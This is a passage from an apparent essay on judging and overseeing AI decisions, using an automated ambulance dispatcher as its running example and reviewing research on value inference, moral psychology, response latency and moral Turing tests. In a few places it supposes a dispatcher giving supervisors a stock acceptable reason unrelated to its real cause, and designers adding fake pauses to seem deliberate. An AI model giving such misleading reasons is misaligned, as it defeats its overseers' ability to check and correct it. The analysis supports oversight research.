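| It has better information | 30% × 100 = 30 | 10 | Hold it back |
| It has a faulty traffic feed | 30% × 100 = 30 (the true chance is 5%) | 10 | Hold it back |
| It gives rare disasters an unusual weight | 5% × 600 = 30 | 10 | Hold it back |
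| It gives this caller's wait a low weight | 5% × 100 = 5 | 4 | Hold it back |

The choice shows only that the chance of harm multiplied by its size was greater than the cost. If the cost is 10, any chance above 10 per cent is enough when the harm is 100, and any harm above 200 is enough when the chance is 5 per cent.

The choice also doesn't make one of these explanations more likely relative to the other. If the supervisor thought beforehand that better information was three times as likely as an unusual weight on disasters, the odds are still three to one after she sees the vehicle stay where it is, because both would lead it to stay. She can rule out only that the machine shares her figures.

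This matters in practice because each explanation calls for a different response. If the machine has better information, overriding it will lead to deaths. If the traffic feed is faulty, somebody should repair it. If the machine is discounting the caller, the city should probably take it out of service.

### Why watching for longer is not enough

The supervisor could not settle the matter by watching the dispatcher for a year. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own. They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want by observing them, but the proof applies equally when a person observes a machine.

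They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, and so represents what the agent wants. The planner p is whatever leads from those wants to behaviour, with all the agent's skill, bias and error. The behaviour itself is the policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The three are related by

p(R) = π

The observer knows the behaviour π perfectly and has to infer the planner p and the reward function R. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, which proves the theorem. The dispatcher's whole record is therefore compatible with a reward function that favours saving patients, one that favours saving fuel, or one that favours nothing at all.

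That planner looks contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Some of the simplest explanations are empty, such as an agent whose only goal is to do whatever it does. Worse, reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation produces another that is about as simple. For example, a dispatcher that wants to save lives and is good at it behaves exactly like one that wants to lose lives and consistently chooses the worst means of doing so.

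They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The proofs about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is very short.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they cannot have got these from observation alone. These assumptions let people dismiss the idea that a competent ambulance service is trying to kill people and failing. A supervisor who judges a human colleague assumes that the colleague doesn't want patients to suffer and notices roughly what other people notice. With these assumptions, the supervisor can settle most cases before investigating.

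This seems a better basis for distinguishing machines from people than opacity, because it explains how people can evaluate one another without seeing into each other's minds. It doesn't show that the assumptions fail for machines. Language models learn from human writing and may have acquired many ordinary human priorities. Whether they have is a question for tests of their moral judgements, and a supervisor who assumes the answer is assuming part of what she is supposed to check.

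### What would separate the explanations

The theorem covers an observer who has only behaviour to go on and makes no assumptions. A city can do better on both counts.

An overseer could run simulated evenings in which it gives the dispatching machine the chance of an emergency. If the harm is set at 100 and the cost of holding the vehicle back at 10, a machine with ordinary weights sends the vehicle whenever the chance is below 10 per cent. A machine that counts the harm as 600 sends it only when the chance is below about 1.7 per cent. The chance at which the machine switches therefore reveals its weights, provided that it uses the stated chance and behaves in the simulation as it does on real nights.

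The city could also compare the machine's choices with what happened afterwards. Suppose the machine held a vehicle back on twenty evenings when the supervisor estimated a 5 per cent chance of the emergency. If her estimate was right, the emergency should occur on about one of those evenings. If the chance was really 30 per cent, it should occur on about six. Four or more would occur less than 2 per cent of the time if she was right, so even a short record can be informative. Such a record would show that the machine is good at picking the evenings, but not that its weights are ordinary, because a machine can predict well and still have unusual weights.

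Engineers can also inspect the system's internals, which they can't easily do with a colleague. If the log shows that the dispatcher never queried the traffic service, better traffic information is unlikely to explain its decision. It is harder to find out how a language model weighs outcomes, because someone has to decide which internal quantities to treat as probability estimates and which as values. Asking the system for its reasons is easy, but the answer helps only if the system can report on its own workings and does so honestly.

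The problem would be smaller if the design separated beliefs from values. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends avoiding uses of AI that largely replace decision-making and leave people to check outputs. It argues that opaque systems can still support high-risk decisions in other roles, as long as somebody can explain the decision. In the ambulance case, an opaque model might supply only the figure of 30 per cent, while a published formula supplies the weights of 100 and 10. Investigators could then test the forecast against events, and citizens could argue about the weights. This design loses any benefit of letting the AI agent handle the whole decision, and it requires somebody to foresee which harms the formula should list.

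### What "alien" could mean

Writers who worry about the content gap sometimes call a machine's values or reasoning alien. They can mean that the machine uses unfamiliar concepts, gives considerations unfamiliar weights, or has no moral reasons at all. Some of these differences cause more trouble than others.

Humphreys briefly raises the possibility of non-human conceptual categories and asks how far people could understand them. The dispatcher might group calls by a pattern of breathing, wording, road and hour that no language has a word for. That would make its reasoning hard to follow, but the pattern might identify patients who are about to get much worse, which everyone accepts as a reason to hurry. People can also develop new concepts, as physicists did with entropy, and doctors could perhaps learn to recognise the dispatcher's pattern once somebody pointed it out. A machine with alien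 concepts may therefore create a knowledge gap without a content gap.

Unfamiliar weights are easier to understand than unfamiliar considerations, but may be harder to accept. Counting a possible disaster as 600 when most people would count it as 100 is unusual, but the consideration is ordinary and a city council could debate the figure. A large enough difference in weight, though, has the effect of a difference in kind. A dispatcher that gave one group's waiting time a ten-thousandth of the usual weight would in practice ignore those people, even if its formula still included them.

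In the phrasing example from the opening section, the system gives the man a lower priority because of how he describes his fall. This case is ambiguous, even though the system seems to have no moral reason for its choice. It may use his phrasing as evidence that he isn't badly hurt, which is a belief about urgency that could be true or false. Or it may give less weight to people who talk as he does. As with the held-back vehicle, the two could produce the same choices. If the system is acting on a belief, that belief may be accurate on average and still unfair, for instance if the phrasing is typical of a dialect whose speakers tend to play down pain. People would then recognise urgency as a moral consideration but object to how the system judges it.

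In Sparrow's view, a machine never faces a moral dilemma. This would make machines "alien" in a more radical sense, since nothing inside them could count as a moral reason, however ordinary their choices. But the same would be true of an automated dispatcher that always did what a conscientious person would do, so the view is of little help to a supervisor who has to tell acceptable dispatches from unacceptable ones.

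### Moral problems that nobody can solve exactly in time

A choice can also look strange because the problem was too large for anyone to solve. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies how quickly the work of finding the morally best option grows with the size of the problem. To isolate this difficulty, Stenseke first imagines an agent with an oracle that returns the moral value of any option in one step. Choosing the best single action is then easy, because comparing ten actions takes only ten queries.

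Plans are different because actions interact. Sending one ambulance north may be wise only if another covers the area it left, so the agent can't score each action separately and add up the scores. With n possible actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to compare. If the order matters too, the number grows roughly as the factorial n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The table uses Stenseke's counting rules, but the speed for each searcher is invented.

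| Possible actions | Combinations | Ordered plans | Person checking one ordered plan a second | Computer checking a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | about a minute | under a millionth of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | 114 days | a hundredth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion | about 210 billion years | about 210 years |

With four actions, the person and the computer can both find the best plan. With ten, only the computer can find it in time to help a patient, and a supervisor cannot repeat its search. With twenty, neither the person nor the computer can find it in time. Faster hardware lets the computer handle only slightly more actions, because each added action multiplies the number of ordered plans. Adding an eleventh action, for example, multiplies it by more than ten.

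Real dispatchers have no oracle and must estimate consequences. A common way to do so is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more or less likely. Stenseke collects results showing that, for networks of arbitrary shape, calculating these probabilities exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Even approximating them is NP-hard in general. Simple networks, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before, are manageable, but a city's emergencies may not have that structure.

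Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but his results concern the worst case, and he acknowledges that they may have limited relevance to many real systems. In a later thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) writes that moral decisions involving planning or causal inference require intractable computation "unless constraining factors are introduced". The Rio de Janeiro formula introduces such a constraint by adding up separate costs. This makes an answer possible in milliseconds because it leaves out some of the ways in which decisions affect one another.

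Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes the stronger claim that a machine which has learned its moral principles from data cannot be a moral agent, because nobody can guarantee that it will always reach a decision. He bases this on the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. His conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Turing's proof rules out one method that works for all programs, but engineers can easily guarantee that a particular program stops. They could give the dispatcher a one-second timer and have it send the nearest ambulance if the timer runs out. Passamonti could answer that a timer isn't moral reasoning, but people also stop deliberating when time is short, and nobody can guarantee that they will reach a decision either.

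Given Stenseke's more modest result, it is more useful for a supervisor to ask whether anyone can name a better plan that was possible at the time than to ask whether the chosen plan was the best. She would generally have to repeat the whole search to confirm that a plan was the best, but she needs only one better plan to show that it wasn't, and comparing two plans may be quick.

The result also suggests another innocent explanation for odd choices, since people and machines both have to use shortcuts and there is no reason to expect them to use the same ones. A supervisor and a dispatcher with the same information and values could still choose differently because they had considered different plans. Stenseke proposes that judgements of responsibility should take the limits of computation into account, to help show whether an agent went wrong morally or lacked the time, memory or knowledge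 to do better. He admits that applying this to people is speculative, since nobody knows whether the brain is a computer or, if it is, what kind.

### Are people any easier to read?

Many critics think the argument sets too strict a requirement for machines, because human minds are inscrutable too. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They think AI is not much worse than people in some respects and better in others.

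Experiments on "choice blindness" support the claim about people. Psychologists show someone two photographs of faces, ask which is more attractive, and then secretly swap the pictures. Most people don't notice, and they give sincere reasons for a choice they never made. A human dispatcher who says "I was keeping one back for the motorway" could likewise be sincerely giving her supervisor a clear and acceptable reason that had nothing to do with her decision.

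One reply is that giving a reason also affects what people do next. A dispatcher who says she was covering the motorway has committed herself. If she leaves it uncovered the following Friday in the same circumstances, her colleagues will want to know why, and she has a motive to avoid that embarrassment. Even if she invented the reason on the night, it can become a true account of how she works. Follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments provide some evidence for this. People who had defended the swapped face tended to choose it when asked again. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the altered opinions persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

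Explanations of AI decisions often lack this effect. In many systems, a separate program analyses the opaque model's choices and produces a plausible summary, but this does not change the model. If the summary gives "minor fall" as the reason when the real cause was the man's phrasing, the model will keep responding to phrasing unless an engineer intervenes. People who are used to human reasons may trust such a summary because they wrongly assume that the system must now act on the stated reason.

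The objection seems most persuasive against the strong form of the argument, which would also rule out judging people. It is less persuasive as a reason to demand no more of machines than of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a reason to take that position seriously. If people can manage with little transparency only because they share assumptions about one another's aims, evaluators who can't rely on those assumptions need more evidence from other sources.

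The reply has weaknesses too. A commitment about future conduct doesn't explain why the man who fell waited. The evidence that people generally live up to their stated reasons is also partly indirect. For example, accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare, but that might be because nobody keeps track of inconsistencies.

The contrast with machines is also not permanent. It applies best to a model with a separate program that explains it. An AI agent built around a language model can write down its reasons and reread them before its next decision, so its explanations could influence what it does later. A city could test how reliably they do so by checking whether the reasons its dispatcher gives one day predict whom it keeps waiting later in the week.

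## Experiments on speed and human moral judgement

The size of the timing gap depends partly on how long people need to judge a decision. The staffing calculation for the ambulance service assumed that a reviewer needs four minutes per dispatch. In psychology experiments, people often need only a few seconds to answer moral questions, and a deadline changes their answers less than an influential theory predicts. But the experiments gave participants all the facts, which a supervisor usually has to find.

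### Quick feelings and slow calculation

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene proposes a "dual-process" theory, in which two kinds of mental process produce moral judgements. Fast emotional reactions tend to lead to deontological judgements, which rest on rights and duties, such as the duty not to kill an innocent person. Slower, controlled thinking tends to lead to utilitarian judgements, which compare outcomes, such as the number of people who survive. If this theory is right, a supervisor with five seconds to decide would lean towards different principles from the same supervisor with five minutes, and a city that hurried its reviewers would change which dispatches they accept.

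Greene and colleagues tested the theory in 2008 with dilemmas such as the "crying baby", in which a parent can save a hidden group from enemy soldiers only by smothering their own child. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, 60 per cent of people choose to smother the baby. Some participants also had to watch a stream of digits while they judged, and respond to every 5. If the theory was right, this extra mental work, or cognitive load, would make utilitarian judgements slower and rarer. Utilitarian judgements became slower but remained just as common, and deontological judgements took no longer than before.

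Greene and colleagues speculated that participants "were determined to push through" the distraction. Scientific American objects that this makes sense only if participants knew in advance that they wanted a utilitarian verdict. The article also suggests a more mundane reason for the delay. Utilitarian judgements often depend on counting lives, and a stream of numbers might make people recheck their count.

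### Experiments with a deadline

A deadline tests the effect of speed on moral judgement more directly than a distraction does. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas. Some students had at most eight seconds to answer once the question appeared, and the rest had to think for three minutes first. The deadline made a clear difference only in three dilemmas, in which someone uses force on an innocent person as a means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Hurried students rejected the sacrifice in 52 per cent of these cases, and students who had to wait did so in 31 per cent. In a second experiment, 80 students were told either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take as long as they liked, and the result was almost the same.

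These results fit Greene's theory, but another group complicates the explanation. Suter and Hertwig distracted a further 34 students for three minutes and then asked them for an intuitive answer. These students rejected the sacrifice in 31 per cent of cases, the same rate as the students who had deliberated for three minutes. Perhaps people can get past a first reaction without consciously thinking about the problem, although the sample is small.

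Larger experiments have mostly failed to find an effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 543 people answered under time pressure and 559 after a delay, and their verdicts did not differ significantly. A separate experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of cognitive load either. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) covers about 1,500 people. Those with more time took more than twice as long to answer, but moral judgements again did not differ significantly.

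In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022), by contrast, utilitarian answers became less common when participants deliberated. The 119 Japanese students in the experiment answered the standard trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. The table compares the results, using only the three forceful dilemmas for Basel.

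| Participants | Favoured the sacrifice when hurried | Favoured it with more time |
|---|---|---|
| 67 students in Basel | 48% | 69% |
| 80 students in Basel | 50% | 68% |
| 1,102 people in the 2016 experiment | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| 119 students in Japan | 52.9% | 43.7% |

The 2016 experiment had more than seven times as many participants as the two Basel experiments together, so it deserves more weight. It included dilemmas like the trolley problem, where Greene's theory predicts little effect, and these could have diluted a real effect in the others. But on average across the published experiments, hurrying or distracting people has little or no effect, even in the forceful dilemmas. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (2024) describes a stricter test, with an eight-second limit that included reading the dilemma. The test found no effect on people's choices, though with only 53 participants it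 could easily have missed a moderate one.

### What a hurried "no" means

The shift in Basel may have had little to do with moral principles. As *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012) points out, people under time pressure might simply say "no" to difficult dilemmas. In most of these experiments, "no" means doing nothing and also counts as the deontological answer, so researchers cannot tell whether people are following a moral rule or being cautious.

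If a supervisor's screen shows "Override this dispatch?", a cautious "no" leaves the machine's choice in place, but if it shows "Approve this dispatch?", the same answer stops the ambulance. A supervisor applying a moral principle would try to reach the same outcome with either wording.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object to sorting answers into utilitarian and deontological, because this works only if people use no other kind of reasoning, a given kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes. A group in which everybody guessed would split evenly over whether to divert the train, yet an even split is usually taken to mean that half the group reasoned in each way.

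Guessing could explain why the hurried students in Basel split almost evenly over the forceful dilemmas. But they were not guessing throughout, since they said "no" only 21 per cent of the time in dilemmas where the harm was a side effect. The hardest cases might still have confused them.

An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Gürçay and Baron (2017) told people to answer either intuitively or after reflection, and the instruction did not reliably predict their verdicts. They also found that people who felt torn sometimes changed their minds, in both directions. Suppose 47 of 100 supervisors would accept a particular dispatch at first glance. If ten of them reject it after reflection and ten of the other 53 accept it, the total is still 47, but a fifth of the supervisors have changed their verdict. An experimenter comparing group averages would report no effect,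 but the change might greatly affect the man who fell, because he depends on one supervisor.

Bago and De Neys (2019) studied how individuals' judgements changed by asking each participant for two answers, the first under a deadline and with a memory task, and the second with no time limit. Those who ended with a utilitarian answer had often given it the first time. *Dual processes and moral conflict* describes earlier experiments in which even people who gave deontological answers were sensitive to the utilitarian side of the dilemma, and remained so under cognitive load. People therefore don't seem to need slow thought to notice that following a rule conflicts with saving more lives.

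People can make moral judgements under a very short time limit if the facts are visible at a glance. In *Effects of Expectation and Speed on Moral Decision-Making*, a thesis at Kyushu University, Ma (2024) asked people to rate photographs of real-world scenes from −10 ("very immoral") to +10 ("very moral"). A cue before each photograph showed whether they had two seconds or could take their time. The limit made them much faster but did not significantly change their ratings. Quick ratings tended to be more extreme, which Ma attributes to how easy the photograph was to judge, since an obviously cruel scene gets a fast and extreme rating with or without a deadline.

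This suggests that a supervisor could reject a flagrantly bad dispatch almost at once if she could see what was wrong with it. The decision to send the distant ambulance was harder to judge because the relevant facts were in the hospital data and the forecast for the evening.

### Verdict and justification

A verdict is the judgement that a decision was or wasn't acceptable. A justification is the facts and reasons somebody can use to defend that verdict to others. The experiments mostly time the verdict. In Basel, students under the eight-second limit took about 27 seconds to read a dilemma and less than three seconds to answer the question that followed. They therefore spent about nine-tenths of their time taking in the facts, even though someone had already gathered these, checked them and put them into a short paragraph. The students answered by clicking a button and didn't have to defend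 their choice.

Before reaching a verdict on the case of the man who fell, a supervisor has to find out how he described his fall, where the ambulances were and what the system predicted would happen next, and decide whether to believe any of it. If her review takes four minutes, including three seconds for the verdict, halving the time for the verdict saves a second and a half, while halving the time for everything else saves almost two minutes. Slow moral reasoning may therefore be much less of an obstacle to fast oversight than the slow delivery of facts.

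How much of this work the supervisor must do depends on the action she plans to take. To hold an ambulance for thirty seconds while she checks something, she needs only a quick judgement based on incomplete facts, as long as a mistaken hold would do little harm. To send a different vehicle, she also has to be right about where both vehicles are and how urgent the call is. To change the classification rule, discipline somebody or explain the wait to the man, she needs a full justification. Malle and colleagues' point that blame carries a burden of proof applies here, and "it looked wrong to me" does not meet it.

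Exchanging reasons may also change the verdict. After the Japanese students discussed the trolley problem in groups, 37.0 per cent gave the utilitarian answer, compared with 43.7 per cent when they deliberated alone. The reasons they heard may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to agree with the group. In either case, a supervisor deciding alone in three seconds may reach a different verdict from an inquiry panel discussing the same facts.

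Even if these experiments show that a deadline leaves verdicts unchanged, they can't establish that the verdicts were right, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer. Suter and Hertwig deliberately chose dilemmas that divided people.

### What people infer from another person's speed

People also use speed as evidence when they judge somebody else's decision. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about two men, Justin and Nate, who each found two wallets full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate decided only after long deliberation. Participants thought Justin had worse moral character than Nate when both men kept the money, but better moral character when both handed the wallets in.

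Participants seem to have judged the two men's characters differently because Justin appeared more certain. They rated his certainty at 6.2 on a seven-point scale and Nate's at 2.3, and this gap accounted for the difference in their judgements of character. Critcher and colleagues compare a decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives. If one side wins at once, it was probably much stronger, while a long contest suggests that the two were nearly equal. A man who agonises before stealing therefore presumably had at least some motive to be honest.

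Comparing two men side by side may have drawn attention to how quickly each decided, so in a second experiment 553 students each read only one version of a story. Pamela is a mother who is short of money. Her rich employer offers to triple her salary if he can adopt her son, and she suspects his intentions. She accepts or refuses after either three seconds or three days. Students judged her more harshly for accepting after three seconds than after three days. When she refused, they gave her slightly more credit for deciding quickly, but a difference that large would turn up by chance about 9 times in 100 even if speed didn't matter. The evidence that quick immoral choices look worse is stronger than the evidence that quick moral ones look better.

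These results qualify the idea that haste is a partial excuse. Pamela could have taken longer, so the students could learn something about her from her three-second decision. A dispatcher who decides in three seconds because a caller is bleeding has no such choice, so observers can learn much less about her motives from her speed. Both stories also have an option that most people would consider plainly wrong. When a dispatcher has to choose between two patients, a long pause need not mean she was tempted to do something bad.

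This reasoning does not carry over easily to a machine. In the earlier invented figures, the two ambulances' penalty totals were close when the man's call had low priority and far apart when it had high priority. A person would probably hesitate only when the totals were close. A program that adds up the points and picks the lower total takes essentially the same time in both cases. Its speed depends on the hardware and the amount of calculation, so a supervisor would be wrong to take a fast answer as a sign of certainty or of indifference to the man.

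### Slow predictions and slow moral choices

People draw conclusions from a machine's speed, and those conclusions depend on the task. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first two, people imagined predicting students' success or a product's sales with the help of either a colleague or an algorithm. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". Participants considered slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm. The differences were small, particularly for the algorithm.

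Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both people and algorithms. But they thought prediction was hard for people and easy for algorithms, so they saw effort as a sign of care in a colleague and no benefit in an algorithm. In a later study with real rewards for predicting sports results, people were also more willing to rely on the algorithm when it answered quickly.

Moral choices seem to reverse the preference. Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness* describes twelve experiments with 6,971 people, who appreciated an AI more when it took longer over moral trade-offs than over non-moral ones with the same structure. This held for classic dilemmas such as the trolley problem and for ordinary decisions about dividing resources. The effect disappeared when the slow decision involved no moral question or no trade-off. The results come from a talk whose abstract gives no effect sizes, so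 it's hard to know how much difference the extra time makes in practice.

The two sets of results are compatible because Efendić and colleagues asked how far people trusted a prediction, while Yang asked how much they appreciated a decision-maker. Yang attributes the preference for slower decisions mainly to a general intuition that good moral decision-makers take their time, rather than to a belief that moral choices are difficult for machines and that slowness therefore indicates better work. On this account, people apply the intuition to machines without inferring much about the machine's mind or the quality of its decision. The preference persisted even when the slower decision led to worse results.

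An ambulance dispatch system has to predict whether the man's condition will get worse and weigh his wait against other people's. If both findings apply, a ten-second pause could make a supervisor trust the system's forecast less but think better of how it weighed the waits, even if the system did nothing during the pause and the only effect was that the man waited longer.

### A pause for show

Designers can deliberately delay a chatbot's answers. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a chatbot for writing tasks or for advice. The software held back each answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then released the words at a fixed rate. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Many attributed the longer delays to deliberation,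 although the delays were unrelated to how the model worked. Tan and colleagues call delay "a tunable design variable" with ethical implications.

The participants were not judging moral dilemmas, but the same technique would work on any screen that shows a machine's decisions. A company could make its automated dispatcher look more conscientious by adding a few seconds' delay and a message about weighing the options. People can also stall for effect, but a coworker would soon notice if someone did it on every call. With a machine, a supervisor may be unable to tell a real delay from an artificial one.

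How the text appears may matter more than the length of the wait. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used records from a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. When a model had already answered the same question, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, and showing a stored one all at once. They found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. These texts won 57 per cent of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29 per cent when they appeared all at once.

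Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect, although the words were identical. They were reacting to the presentation but citing the content to explain their choice, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended a face they hadn't chosen. When answers appeared gradually, longer waits didn't detectably improve voters' opinions of them. This limits how far Tan's result applies to everyday use, and suggests that a designer who wants a machine to look thoughtful should show its text gradually instead of delaying it.

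PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports on research into how people compare a reasoner who deliberates with one who follows intuition. On objective problems, participants preferred the slow reasoner even when the researchers described both as equally accurate. They did so even when they had only a few seconds to answer or had to do a memory task at the same time. The belief that slow thinking is better seems to be a quick intuition, so putting supervisors under time pressure wouldn't protect them from it.

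### When a machine's effort is informative

Some machines put more work into harder problems. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and researchers can measure its effort by the length of that text. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares such models with people on dilemmas in content moderation, the job of deciding which posts a website should remove. The models tended to write longer reasoning for the cases that took people longer. The length of a model's reasoning can therefore help indicate how difficult a case is, though the correlation doesn't show that models reason as people do.

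The pattern doesn't hold for every task. In *MentisOculi* (2026), people reliably spent more time on harder visual puzzles, while Google's Gemini 3 model wrote no more at the highest difficulty level than two levels below it. So a supervisor couldn't assume that short reasoning from the dispatcher meant an easy call. She would first have to check a sample of past calls to see whether the dispatcher writes more about the ones that experienced staff find hard. She would also need to get the reasoning's length from the system's log, because the delay on her screen depends on network traffic and any pause the designer added.

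## Tests comparing machine and human moral judgement

Even if a supervisor learns from the log that the dispatcher did a lot of reasoning about the man's call, she can't assume that it weighed his wait as a person would. Researchers have looked for evidence by giving machines and people the same moral questions and comparing their answers. More recently, they have also compared machines' answers with how the machines act.

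### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that a computer passes if the people questioning it cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the idea to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). A machine passes their moral Turing test if judges cannot tell its moral answers or conduct from a person's. The test has a practical advantage because judges don't have to agree on a moral theory first. They only have to recognise how people talk about right and wrong.

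A machine could fail this test by being better than people. If a machine dispatcher explained its decisions more clearly and fairly than any human dispatcher, judges would soon learn to spot it. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which answers are more moral, and the machine passes if its answers are judged at least as moral as the person's.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) seem to have been the first to run either test systematically. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, they tried simplified versions of both on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Five of their ten short scenarios described moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Students in an introductory philosophy course explained why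 each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers picked the best explanations. GPT-4 had one attempt at each scenario.

A sample of 286 American adults then compared the explanations in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They found GPT-4's explanations more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more. The preference was widespread but slight, with a median score for overall quality of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (always preferring GPT-4) to +10 (always preferring the student). Only seven participants suspected that some of the explanations weren't written by humans.

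The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good. However, most participants said that word choice and length also differed, and GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer on average, so the test may partly have measured style.

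These results show little about hard decisions. The scenarios covered acts such as armed robbery, which most people already agree is wrong, and none required GPT-4 to choose between two patients. The experiment also collected only one answer per scenario, so it couldn't show whether GPT-4 would give the same verdict if the question were worded differently.

### Imitation or verification

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to imitation as a standard, however well researchers run the test. They argue that it allows deception, inadequate reasoning and conduct that falls short of what the machine is capable of.

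The ambulance case shows how each could happen. An automated dispatcher might have learned that supervisors accept the sentence "I was keeping one back for the motorway", and give it whatever the real cause of its decision. It might copy the poor reasons that people often accept from one another. If it could foresee emergencies that no person would, it might have to ignore them to remain convincing.

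Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, in which designers would build a system that represents its norms explicitly and reasons transparently, so that its reasoning reliably indicates what it will do. If the city decided that a caller's dialect must never count against him, an inspector could find that rule in the program and check that the program applies it to every decision.

Verification is a better standard for a supervisor who has to answer for the machine's decisions. The Rio de Janeiro formula could meet it, but a language model has no list of norms to inspect, so a city that insisted on verification might have to limit the model to forecasts. Verification also requires somebody to settle disagreements about which norms to write down, which the judges in a moral Turing test can avoid.

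Philosophers still dispute the test. Bohn defended it in *The Moral Turing Test*, and again in 2025 after Diane Proudfoot contrasted it with Turing's original. Even a critic could accept that imitation provides some evidence about the content gap, because if readers mistake a machine's moral explanations for a student's, those explanations at least contain considerations that people recognise.

### How alien are language models?

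GPT-4's explanation of the robbery gives ordinary moral reasons: intimidation, the victim's right to safety and the harm of feeding an addiction. Writers in Wiener's time had better grounds to expect machines to judge strangely, because Samuel's program learned only from games of checkers, which contain no information about what people owe one another. A language model learns from a vast record of people praising, blaming and excusing each other, and it probably has to learn what people treat as important to predict that record well.

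This is a serious argument against the claim that machines' moral content must be foreign to people. It also gives the supervisor some reason to assume about the dispatcher what she assumes about her colleagues. She could start by guessing that a model trained on human writing treats pain and danger as reasons to hurry, and then look for exceptions.

A machine can mention all the usual moral considerations and still weigh them differently from people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports an example involving omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. People have this bias, but language models given the same dilemmas as a representative American sample favoured inaction more strongly. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whichever choice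 that meant, so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

The researchers traced both biases mainly to the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If that is right, a model may learn familiar moral considerations from human text, and a company's later training may then change how much each one counts. The models in the study are now old, so the biases may be larger or smaller in current ones.

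A tendency to answer "no" is easy to mistake for a moral preference, as in the experiments on hurried students. *OMIT the Action* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, for measuring omission bias independently of how a question is framed. To see why framing matters, suppose a tester asks the ambulance dispatcher about the near ambulance in two ways.

| "Should it go to the caller?" | "Should it stay where it is?" | What the answers suggest |
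|---|---|---|
| No | No | A leaning towards "no" |
| Yes | Yes | A leaning towards "yes" |
| No | Yes | A preference for keeping it back |
| Yes | No | A preference for sending it |

A preference for keeping the ambulance back still wouldn't prove omission bias, because the dispatcher might have a good reason to protect the district's cover. The tester could distinguish the two by changing the default. If the ambulance is already driving to the caller, keeping it in reserve requires an order to turn round. A dispatcher protecting cover would give that order, while one that favours inaction would let the ambulance continue. Omission bias would be particularly hard to notice in practice, since a supervisor with a milder form of it may also prefer to leave vehicles where they are.

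### Moral facts among other facts

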